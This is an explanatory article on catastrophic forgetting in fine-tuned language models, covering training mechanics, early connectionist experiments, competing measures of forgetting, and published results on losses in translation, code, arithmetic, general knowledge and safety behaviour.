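# Catastrophic forgetting in language models fine-tuned on narrow data

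## How a language model is trained, and then trained further

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on a new task badly damages its performance on tasks it could already do. In language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it usually happens during fine-tuning. For example, a developer might train a general-purpose model further on thousands of legal or medical questions and find that it has become worse at translation or arithmetic, which the new data did not cover. The starting model is the model just before fine-tuning. The new task is whatever the fine-tuning data contain, and an old task is anything the starting model could do that those data leave out.

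Researchers disagree about whether better engineering can eliminate forgetting or whether it follows from gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks. Much of the disagreement depends on details of that procedure.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

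P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The network's last layer does not produce probabilities directly. It produces one raw score per token, a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For the prompt "The capital of France is", a model with a toy vocabulary of three tokens might assign a logit of 4 to "Paris", 2 to "Lyon" and 1 to "the". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If later training raises the logit of "Lyon" to 4 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probability of "Paris" drops to about 49%. Because the probabilities must sum to 100%, a right answer can become less likely merely because another token's logit rises.

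Training needs a single number for how badly the model is doing, and for language models that number is the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a training text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the logarithm, and flip the sign. The loss is the average over all n positions:

loss = −(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With the original logits, the loss at that position is 0.17 if the next token is "Paris" and 3.17 if it is "the". The loss would be zero only if the model gave all its probability to the actual next token.

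### The gradient step

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into logits. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes these entries, working backwards from the output layer. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

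new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the current data

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. "The current data" means a batch, a modest sample of training texts, and each step uses a new batch. The loss is computed only on that batch. If the batch contains only contract law, the formula has no term for how the weight change affects the model's French.

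Most language-model training uses a refinement of this rule called Adam. Adam replaces the latest gradient with a running average of past gradients, which partly cancels the noise of single batches. It also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the first average by the square root of the second, which gives each weight its own step size. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another a steady gradient of 0.1, the two move about equally far. Both averages come from the current run's batches, so Adam uses no more information about tasks missing from those batches than the plain rule does.

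### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A new model starts with random weights. During pretraining, it learns about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens in a vast body of text, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. French prose, Python code and worked arithmetic keep appearing throughout that text, so if one training step makes the model worse at French, more French text will soon follow to repair the damage.

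Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller and usually narrower set of texts, so training no longer repairs damage to abilities that those texts don't exercise. Practitioners make smaller updates to the weights at this stage. Lambert reports that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in fine-tuning, which is thirty times smaller. The batches also shrank, from 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens (for the version with 7 billion weights) to 256 prompts with their answers. Practitioners already treat the general abilities gained in pretraining as something careless training can damage, and Lambert says one purpose of the smaller batches is to preserve those abilities while fitting the narrower data.

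Supervised fine-tuning is further training to imitate a fixed set of example answers. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a model that has only been pretrained may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in its training text. After supervised fine-tuning on questions paired with answers, it replies that the capital of France is Paris. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, but developers usually compute it only on the tokens of the answer. The examples can cover many subjects. Developers fine-tuned Tülu 3, another open model, on about a million examples, including mathematics and code. Such a set leaves out far less than a few thousand legal questions do.

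In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers instead of fixed examples. Suppose the prompt is 17 × 24 and the model, sampled four times, answers 408 twice, 398 once and 418 once. A checking program scores the correct answers 1 and the wrong ones 0. In a common version of the method, the update makes answers that score above the average more likely and the others less likely. This is still a gradient step on the current data, but with a different objective. Tülu 3's last training stage was a small run of this kind, on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could verify.

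Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data, and answers written by a person or a different model are called off-policy. Lambert notes that usage varies. In the strict sense, on-policy answers must come from the model exactly as it is at the current training step, but many papers on language models also count answers from a slightly earlier version.

Training of either kind changes the model's output probabilities, and KL divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

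KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. Suppose a starting model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10% on some prompt, and fine-tuning changes these to 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.31 with the fine-tuned model as P and the starting model as Q, and 0.23 with the roles swapped. Because the order matters, a paper that reports a KL divergence has to state which distribution came first.

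Reinforcement learning often has this quantity built into its objective. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and trains the new one to maximise

average reward − β × KL(current model‖starting model)

where β is a number that the developer chooses. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. The penalty applies on the prompts used in training, so it does not directly control what the model does with prompts of other kinds.

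LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits which weights training can change. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA freezes every number and adds to the matrix the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096. Training adjusts only the thin matrices, which hold 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% of the original count. The method is called "low-rank" because this product can alter the large matrix along only eight directions. It saves a great deal of memory. The frozen weights don't change, but the model computes with the sum of the original matrix and the product, so its behaviour on old tasks can still change.

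### The first reports of forgetting

Psychologists encountered catastrophic forgetting decades before large language models existed. In the 1980s, many hoped to model human memory with small neural networks trained by backpropagation. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tried to teach such a network arithmetic in the order a child might learn it.

The network was tiny, with 28 input units, 50 hidden units between input and output, and 24 output units, according to Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), who rebuilt it in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* Twelve input units represented each of the two digits in a problem, and the remaining four represented the operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units out of its twelve, so 1 and 2, for example, shared two units.

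*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, describes an experiment in which a network learned addition facts in two stages. It first learned the seventeen "ones" facts (1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+2 up to 1+9) perfectly. It then trained only on the seventeen "twos" facts (2+1 up to 2+9 and 1+2 up to 9+2). Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five passes through the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Most of the loss came in the first two passes. Hetherington and Seidenberg cite figures from the same work showing accuracy of 57% after one pass and 30% after two.

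Fifty hidden units were enough to hold both sets of facts. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network of the same design on problems drawn at random from the whole range of single-digit sums, so that ones and twos were mixed together, it learned them all. The forgetting therefore came from training on one set after the other.

Hetherington and Seidenberg reproduced the result after fixing a small flaw in the design. The sums 1+2 and 2+1 had appeared in both sets, so they assigned each to only one, which left sixteen facts per set. Averaged over five runs, the number of ones facts the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five.

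They doubted, however, that "catastrophic" was the right word. In a further experiment, they trained the network on the twos and then on a mixture of the ones it had learned first and a new set of threes. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes, and over the first 25 passes the network made fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, so some trace of the ones must have remained in the weights. French adds that later studies found deeper forgetting in some cases, so networks do not always relearn quickly.

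*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) extended the evidence from a toy arithmetic problem to recognition memory, the task of telling studied items from new ones. Ratcliff trained multilayer encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input at their output, on items in sequence. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, their ability to tell studied items from new ones also declined or fluctuated, instead of improving as expected. Ratcliff tested several types of network and several input sizes, so the forgetting is hard to blame on a quirk of McCloskey and Cohen's set-up.

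Researchers disagreed almost at once about what caused the forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen, like Ratcliff, suspected the cause was that a network uses a single set of weights for everything it knows, which is also what allows it to generalise to cases it has not seen. In 1990 Kortge argued that the backpropagation learning rule was at fault, not the shared weights. He modified the rule to concentrate its changes on the novel part of each new pattern, and forgetting decreased.

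Most of these small early networks started from random weights and knew nothing except the first list. McRae and Hetherington, whose work French also reviews, first pretrained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, and it then learned new material without catastrophic interference. They attributed this to new examples from such a domain resembling old ones closely enough to fit in without disturbing them. Language is also highly regular, so by their reasoning a model pretrained on a large part of the written web should forget fairly little.

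## What counts as catastrophic forgetting

Whether pretrained language models forget little depends partly on how researchers measure forgetting, and the common measures can give conflicting results for the same model.

The basic definition compares a model with its earlier self. Test the starting model on an old task, fine-tune it on the new one, then repeat the test with the same questions:

forgetting = old-task loss after fine-tuning − old-task loss before

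or, for a test that marks each answer right or wrong,

forgetting = old-task accuracy before fine-tuning − old-task accuracy after

A positive result means that the model got worse, and a negative result means that it improved, since training on one task sometimes helps with another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined a version called backward transfer for networks that learn a series of tasks. For each earlier task, they subtracted the accuracy just after the network learned it from the accuracy at the end of the series, then averaged the differences, so a negative value means forgetting. A pretrained model didn't learn French at a single moment, so its score before fine-tuning has to serve as the baseline.

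Some studies use the model's best score so far as the baseline, which can make noise look like forgetting. Suppose a model's true success rate on a problem stays at 50% throughout training, and researchers sample 16 answers at each of ten checkpoints. The best checkpoint will score around 70% by luck, so a typical later one will seem to have lost 20 points. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes this bias and checks for it by randomly splitting the 160 answers sampled for each prompt into two halves, so that luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other.

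### Loss, averages and single questions

Loss is the most sensitive measure. It is measured in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, and a rise of 0.69 nats on a token means the token's probability has halved. If fine-tuning cuts the probability of "Paris" from 84% to 42% and spreads the rest thinly over many other tokens, the loss rises by 0.69 nats, but accuracy doesn't change because "Paris" is still the most probable token.

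Loss is an imperfect measure of forgetting because it averages over tokens, many of them easy to predict. *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) suggests that good predictions of common tokens may hide lost information about rarer ones, and instead measures how often the model's top choice is the correct token. A high loss may also reflect something the model never knew. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) therefore replaces the true next token with the starting model's own prediction, so the loss measures how far the fine-tuned model has moved from the starting model.

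Most studies report forgetting as the change in score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. The change can be expressed in percentage points or relative to the starting score. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) divides each fall by the starting score, so a drop from 80% to 70% counts as 12.5% and a drop from 40% to 30% as 25%. Averaging over several benchmarks lets a gain on one cancel a loss on another. *InstructReplay* (2026) prevents this by setting every gain to zero before averaging the declines on its five benchmarks. It also reports the largest single decline.

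The same cancelling happens inside a single benchmark. Take 1,000 questions, of which the starting model answers 700 correctly. Fine-tuning turns 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test both before and after fine-tuning, but 10% of its answers change from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing average scores is the wrong way to count knowledge, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. The paper's measure, applied to almost 30 combinations of model and training, counts the two kinds of change separately. In this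 example, it gives 10% forgetting and 10% backward transfer, while the change in the average is zero.

Losses and gains can also nearly cancel in real models. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. They also report the share of initially correct answers that stay correct, which they call retention. In the 1,000-question example, retention is 600 out of 700, or 86%.

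Counting single answers also has a weakness, because guessing inflates both counts. Suppose each question has four options and the model either answers correctly every time or picks at random. A score of 70% on 1,000 questions then means 600 reliable answers and 400 random picks, of which 100 were right by luck. If fine-tuning causes no forgetting but the model picks at random again on the same 400 questions, about 75 of the 100 lucky answers will turn wrong, and about 75 of the 300 unlucky ones will turn right. Most of the 100 changes in each direction could therefore be luck.

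Harmon and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the share of answers that were right by luck before training by the share of all answers that were wrong after it, and subtracting the result. Here that is 10% × 30% = 3%, or 30 questions. This correction is too small because it uses the model's overall error rate of 30%, while a random guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. It would be right if the questions the model had guessed at were no harder for it after training than the others, which is unlikely. However, a model that tends to repeat its guesses would lose fewer lucky answers than this arithmetic predicts.

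Scoring errors can also look like forgetting. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on Greek, a software bug put a stray marker in front of correct answers, and the automatic judge marked them wrong. After the researchers fixed the bug, the scores showed a gain instead of a loss.

All these measures test the model straight after fine-tuning. Hetherington and Seidenberg's experiments suggested another measure, how much faster a network learns the old task the second time. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared the two approaches on small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits. RMSProp, an optimiser related to Adam, kept by far the most accuracy on the old task, but plain gradient descent did best on relearning, so which method seems to forget less can depend on the choice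 of measure alone.

### Changes that are not forgetting

Overfitting is a failure on the new task. A model that has memorised 3,000 legal questions but does badly on fresh ones has overfitted, whether or not it can still translate French. If it does well on fresh legal questions but can no longer translate, it has forgotten without overfitting. Detecting forgetting therefore requires testing the model on an old task.

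Fine-tuning sometimes damages performance on both the new task and the old ones. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of judging the stance of Chinese texts. At their highest learning rate, accuracy on the new task fell by 2 points and average accuracy on four old tasks fell by 28. At a learning rate a hundred times lower, accuracy on the new task rose by 12 points and accuracy on the old ones barely changed. The first run meets the definition of forgetting, but it is poor evidence that learning something new requires losing something old, because the model didn't improve on the new task. Studies of forgetting therefore need to report new-task performance as well.

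A fine-tuned model can also keep its old abilities but become harder to train on new tasks, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. To detect it, one can train both the starting model and the fine-tuned model on a new task and compare how well they learn it.

In unlearning, developers remove knowledge on purpose, so only unwanted damage to other knowledge resembles catastrophic forgetting. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses one set of questions to measure the intended forgetting and another to measure "utility", meaning what the model should keep. A lower score on questions about dangerous biology is then a success, while a lower score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, is damage. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) makes forgetting part of the training objective by pushing the model towards giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The model then produces gibberish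 on the targeted inputs, as intended.

The hardest distinction is between forgetting and the change the developer wanted. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) extends forgetting beyond lost knowledge to any systematic change that makes a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability worse. It acknowledges that some changes are good or bad depending on the application. For example, shorter answers may suit a customer-service bot but frustrate a student.

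KL divergence from the starting model measures how much the outputs changed, not whether they got worse, so it can't show whether a model has forgotten. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared it with declines in instruction-following and mathematics. Larger divergence correlated with more forgetting for one training dataset, but the correlation was often negative for another. Each correlation is rough because it uses only six data points.

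*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that doesn't depend on test scores: a learner forgets if training on its own predictions changes them on average, even though they contain nothing new to it. For example, a learner that has seen 7 heads in 10 coin tosses might predict heads with probability 0.7. If it trains on one more toss drawn from that prediction, its probability of heads will move to 8/11 with probability 0.7 and to 7/11 with probability 0.3. The average is exactly 0.7, so this learner does not forget.

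They found that neural networks trained by gradient descent fail this test even when the task never changes. That makes the definition useful for theory, but it covers far more than the losses of ability that worry developers. It also can't be used to tell whether a model can still translate, because that requires someone to choose translation as the old task and decide what counts as a good answer.

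### Three hard cases

In the first case, a model answers unrelated prompts with labels from its training set. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, to classify whether one sentence follows from another (*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*). The only answers in the training data were "True" and "False". After 300 steps, the model answered 90% of trivia questions with one of those two words. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests to translate English into German.

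The benchmark average collapses here, and a question-by-question count shows that the model now gets wrong nearly every question it used to get right. Loss rises too, and it also distinguishes degrees of damage. If the right answer's probability falls from 60% to 3%, the loss rises by 3 nats, and if it falls to 0.06%, the loss rises by 6.9 nats. Accuracy treats both drops the same. A multiple-choice test that only compares the probabilities of the listed options could miss the problem entirely, because "True" isn't one of those options.

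Suppose someone asks a model in French for the capital of the United Kingdom, and after fine-tuning it replies "London" instead of "Londres". Loss on the expected answer rises. An exact-match program marks the reply wrong and counts a right-to-wrong change, while a judge that checks only the fact marks it right and reports no forgetting. A multiple-choice test with lettered options would probably show no forgetting either. *LinguaMap* (2026) scores correctness in any language separately from the share of replies in the intended language. By that scoring, the model has kept the fact but lost some of its ability to answer in French, which counts as forgetting if answering in French was part of the old task.

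In the last case, a model still assigns a higher probability to the right old answer than to the wrong one, but assigns a new-task word a higher probability than either. Suppose the old task was to label film reviews "positive" or "negative" and the new one is to label news articles by topic. For a favourable review, the starting model assigns a probability of 90% to "positive" and 8% to "negative". After fine-tuning, it assigns 90% to "Sports", 4% to "positive" and 0.2% to "negative". The loss rises by 3.1 nats and the answer changes from right to wrong, so the benchmark average falls too. But "positive" is now 20 times as likely as "negative", up from 11 times, so a test that allowed only those two words would find no forgetting.

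Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, observed almost exactly this in Pythia-410M, a small open model. In three runs where the two tasks used different answer words, accuracy on the old task fell to zero when the model could choose any token. When its choice was limited to the two old answers, it was right 63%, 78% and 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In two runs with another small model, the old-task loss improved while accuracy fell, because the model had become better at telling the old answers apart but gave them less probability overall.

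All three models have forgotten something by the performance definition, since they no longer give the answer the old task requires. None of these measures can show whether the ability is still in the weights.

### How much is catastrophic?

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold at which forgetting becomes catastrophic. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato apply the word to "large" negative backward transfer, and *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) applies it to "substantial degradation". Thede and colleagues set the threshold at a relative fall of more than 20%, but they chose that number to make their results easier to read, and they use the exact figures in their analysis.

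Any single number seems unlikely to work, because nats don't convert into percentage points and the same fall means different things at different starting scores. A model that scores 30% on a four-option test is only slightly better than guessing, which would score 25%. If it drops to 25%, it loses that whole advantage, but the relative fall is 17%, which Thede and colleagues would class as "major" but not "catastrophic". A model that drops from 90% to 70% still answers most questions correctly, but they would class its relative fall of 22% as "catastrophic".

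Anyone setting a threshold would also have to specify whether it applies to the average drop across old tasks or to the largest drop on any one of them. In the failed run by Cho and colleagues, scores on the four tasks fell by 28 points on average, but the score on the worst-hit task fell by 63.

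## What narrowly fine-tuned models lose

Fine-tuned models usually lose some of their old abilities faster than others. In published studies, the largest drops tend to be on tasks such as translation, coding and arithmetic, where the model must write out an answer in a form that doesn't appear in the new data. Scores on common-sense multiple-choice tests often barely change, and some rise.

### Early results on large models

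OpenAI ran into the problem while fine-tuning GPT-3 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Paid reviewers then ranked the model's answers, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the model to give answers that this network rated highly. Most of the prompts were in English and came from OpenAI's customers. Reviewers much preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's, but it scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests.

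The table gives scores for the largest version, which has 175 billion weights, tested without worked examples in the prompt. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. HellaSwag tests whether the model can pick the most plausible ending to a short passage.

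| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Reinforcement learning left the model worse at translating French than the smallest GPT-3 in the study, which scored 30.7 and had less than a hundredth as many weights. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax". To reduce them, they combined each reinforcement-learning update with an update on ordinary pretraining text. This recovered about two-thirds of the loss in translation and more than three-quarters of the loss on SQuADv2, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's.

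Performance on DROP hardly recovered when the prompt contained no examples. With a few worked examples, the repaired model scored 33.3, compared with 35.3 for GPT-3 and 35.9 for the model with supervised fine-tuning alone. Since examples show the model what kind of answer to give, much of the apparent loss on DROP probably came from how it answered.

A stronger KL penalty did not substitute for pretraining text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its default on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the regressions on DROP and SQuADv2 remained and the reward fell sharply. The penalty applies only on the training prompts, which contained little that resembled these tests.

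Wang and colleagues found that losses of this kind can come from what they call format specialisation. Their fine-tuned mT5 model had learned the form of its new answers and applied it everywhere, so it answered even trivia questions with "True" or "False". To find out when this happened, they made a copy of the training set with the labels shuffled. Shuffling removed the link between each pair of sentences and its label, so a model could learn from the copy only that answers are "True" or "False". At the first training step, the gradients on the shuffled and real data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. By step 400 the similarity had fallen to about 0.2, showing that the model had learned the format first and the task afterwards.

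The model could still do old tasks whose format was similar to that of the new one. After fine-tuning, its accuracy with one worked example in the prompt rose from 46% to 73% on another test of whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from 17.6% to 0.15% on trivia. Its translation and summarisation scores fell to zero.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5 to translate English into French. Its BLEU score for English to German, with four examples in the prompt, fell from 8.8 to 0.2, presumably because the model had learned to answer in French. They then tried training in two stages. First, they froze the weights and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before each prompt, which encoded most of the task's format. Then they trained the weights with those vectors in place, and removed the vectors when testing other tasks. With this method, the German score rose from 8.8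 to 15.6. Training on French therefore helped the model translate into German, but ordinary fine-tuning had cancelled the benefit.

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023), Luo and colleagues trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights on five writing tasks in turn, including simplifying text, explaining why sentences are related and writing headlines. The accuracy of BLOOMZ-7.1B, a multilingual model, fell from 33.1% to 25.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, and from 49% to 33% on reading comprehension.

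Earlier training on varied instructions seemed to offer some protection. LLaMA-7B dropped from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, while Alpaca, the same model after fine-tuning on 52,000 assorted instructions, dropped from 39.3% to 29.9%. The models also became somewhat less biased. In a test that pairs stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, BLOOMZ-7.1B favoured the stereotype 65.8% of the time before the narrow fine-tuning and 60.6% afterwards.

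### Translation, code and arithmetic

A model that handles 20 languages can translate in 380 directions, and fine-tuning usually covers a few of them. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* reports that in earlier studies of dedicated translation models, and of some large pretrained ones, fine-tuning almost entirely destroyed the ability to translate in the directions it left out. A model could also keep one direction and lose its reverse. Results for large language models have been mixed.

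Training on translation also damages other abilities, including some that a translator needs. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model, to translate between Spanish and English. The model's average score on general benchmarks fell by 11.0 points. It also became worse at following instructions about the translation, such as a request for formal language or a particular grammatical gender. A method that discourages changes to important weights reduced the benchmark drop to 1.7 points, but control over formality and gender stayed almost as poor as before.

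Some of the steepest losses in coding ability come from training on mathematics. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) trained every weight of two open models on MetaMathQA, a collection of maths questions with worked answers, and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Llama3-8B fell from 59.1% to 18.9% and Qwen2-7B from 76.8% to 18.9%, while their scores on the new task rose by only 2.6 and 1.0 points. Both models finished with exactly 31 problems right, which is odd and could be a copying error, although the averages in the paper agree with both figures. Llama3-8B also lost 22 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Qwen2-7B lost 8. When trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, the models lost only two or three points on HumanEval.

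Other narrow training does little harm. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write FORM, a language for symbolic algebra, using a memory-saving version of LoRA. The model's HumanEval score fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, a difference of one problem, though HumanEval is a mild test of forgetting here because FORM is also code. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, fell from 92.0% to 90.5%, or three of the 200 problems tested. Only the drop on MMLU, from 76.5% to 73.9% over 9,183 questions, is clearly larger than chance.

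Fine-tuning can sharply reduce a model's accuracy in arithmetic while its common sense appears intact. *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) reports that one fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.7% on GSM8K but went from 60.8% to 61.2% on HellaSwag. The paper suggests that structural knowledge persisted. However, the tests may explain part of the contrast, because GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, whereas HellaSwag scoring usually just compares the probabilities of the listed endings.

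Habits learned in fine-tuning can interfere with arithmetic that a model could already do. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on iGSM, a set of maths problems whose solutions define variables and build up equations step by step. Before fine-tuning, the model could make 78 from 77, 55 and 56 by adding 56 to 77 and subtracting 55. Afterwards, it no longer searched for a combination that worked. Instead, it defined variables, set up equations in the iGSM style and got the answer wrong, though it still put its answer in a box as instructed.

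Maths training can damage performance on language tasks in the same way. Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, trained Flan-T5-Base, a small model with 250 million weights, on mathematics alone. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 3.1% to 12.0%. On MultiNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 16.5%, all within the first 1,000 steps. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, so the model was probably often giving answers that weren't among them.

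Fine-tuning on maths problems can lower a model's scores in maths itself. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on synthetic maths problems, and its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 46.2% to 39.7%. About 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong, so only about 2.6% went from wrong to right. The paper attributes the drop to forgetting. But maths was the task being trained, so the training data could equally have taught the model a worse way of solving problems.

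Published losses can also look worse than they are when researchers leave out tests on which the model improved. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) trained Llama 2-7B on MetaMath and measured forgetting on five common-sense tests. It excluded two others, WinoGrande and BoolQ, on the grounds that the model improved on them and an improvement isn't forgetting. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, but the average of the other five overstates how much maths training harms common sense.

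### General knowledge and following instructions

Harmon and colleagues ran the widest survey, testing their models on 12 public benchmarks divided into almost 100 subjects. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points, after they corrected for guessing. "Could lose" is the estimated share of questions that the starting model answered correctly without guessing.

| Model | Further training | Lost | Could lose | Gained |
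|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 1.3 | 79.0 | 1.4 |
| LIMO (32B) | Small set of worked reasoning | 2.6 | 74.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | Large amounts of code | 7.6 | 60.4 | 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama (8B) | Worked reasoning from a stronger model | 9.3 | 54.5 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math (7B) | Large amounts of mathematics | 12.9 | 60.4 | 6.3 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | Worked reasoning about code | 17.7 | 62.4 | 6.7 |
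| OpenMath2 (8B) | Worked mathematics | 28.8 | 54.5 | 4.2 |

Most of these losses are far smaller than those in experiments designed to study forgetting, and Harmon and colleagues conclude that training in stages doesn't automatically make a model forget what it learned in pretraining. Their sample is biased towards that conclusion because it consists of models that developers chose to release. INTELLECT-2 may have kept its knowledge mainly because training barely changed the model, which made negligible gains even on the maths tests it was trained for.

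Some old abilities improved a great deal. R1-Distill-Llama gained 35.0 points in mathematics and lost only 3.3, and it gained 28.9 in logic and lost only 4.8. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in models like this to better instruction following, because an untuned model often needs a carefully written prompt to use the abilities it already has. The same model lost 29.0 of a possible 79.1 points in the category they call "culture". That category has only two tests, one on judging whether statements about sport are plausible and one on recommending films, so the result is weak evidence about culture more broadly.

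The largest losses seem to be partly failures to follow instructions. OpenMath2 was trained on mathematics, yet it lost 17.1 of a possible 30.5 points on multiple-choice maths and gained only 6.9. So much maths training is unlikely to have removed that much mathematical knowledge. Harmon and colleagues read the answers of models trained on code and found that some gave a number instead of the required letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which lost 21.4 of a possible 50.1 points, sometimes produced random text in several languages.

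Prompting also changed the result. The Qwen2.5-Coder models seemed to forget a lot when Harmon and colleagues questioned them in a chat format, but much less when the prompt contained worked examples. Even if a model still has the knowledge, its poorer answers in the chat format are a real loss for a developer whose product depends on answers in a fixed format.

### Safety training

Safety training is also an earlier stage of training, and later fine-tuning can undo some of it by accident. Researchers at Meta compared it with other kinds of training. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on one task and then on another, using 2,261 examples of each, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. Three tasks tested capability, with questions about science and common sense. The other three concerned safety:

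- ToxiGenQA asks whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic.
- BBQ asks questions that invite the model to rely on a stereotype.
- SaFeRDialogues asks for a suitable reply after someone objects to an offensive remark.

In all nine pairings of a safety task with a capability task, training on the second task lowered performance on the first by more when the safety task came first. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety and 3.8 for capability. In one of the most lopsided pairings, training on science questions after BBQ cut accuracy on BBQ from about 98% to 55%, while the reverse order cut accuracy on the science questions by about one point.

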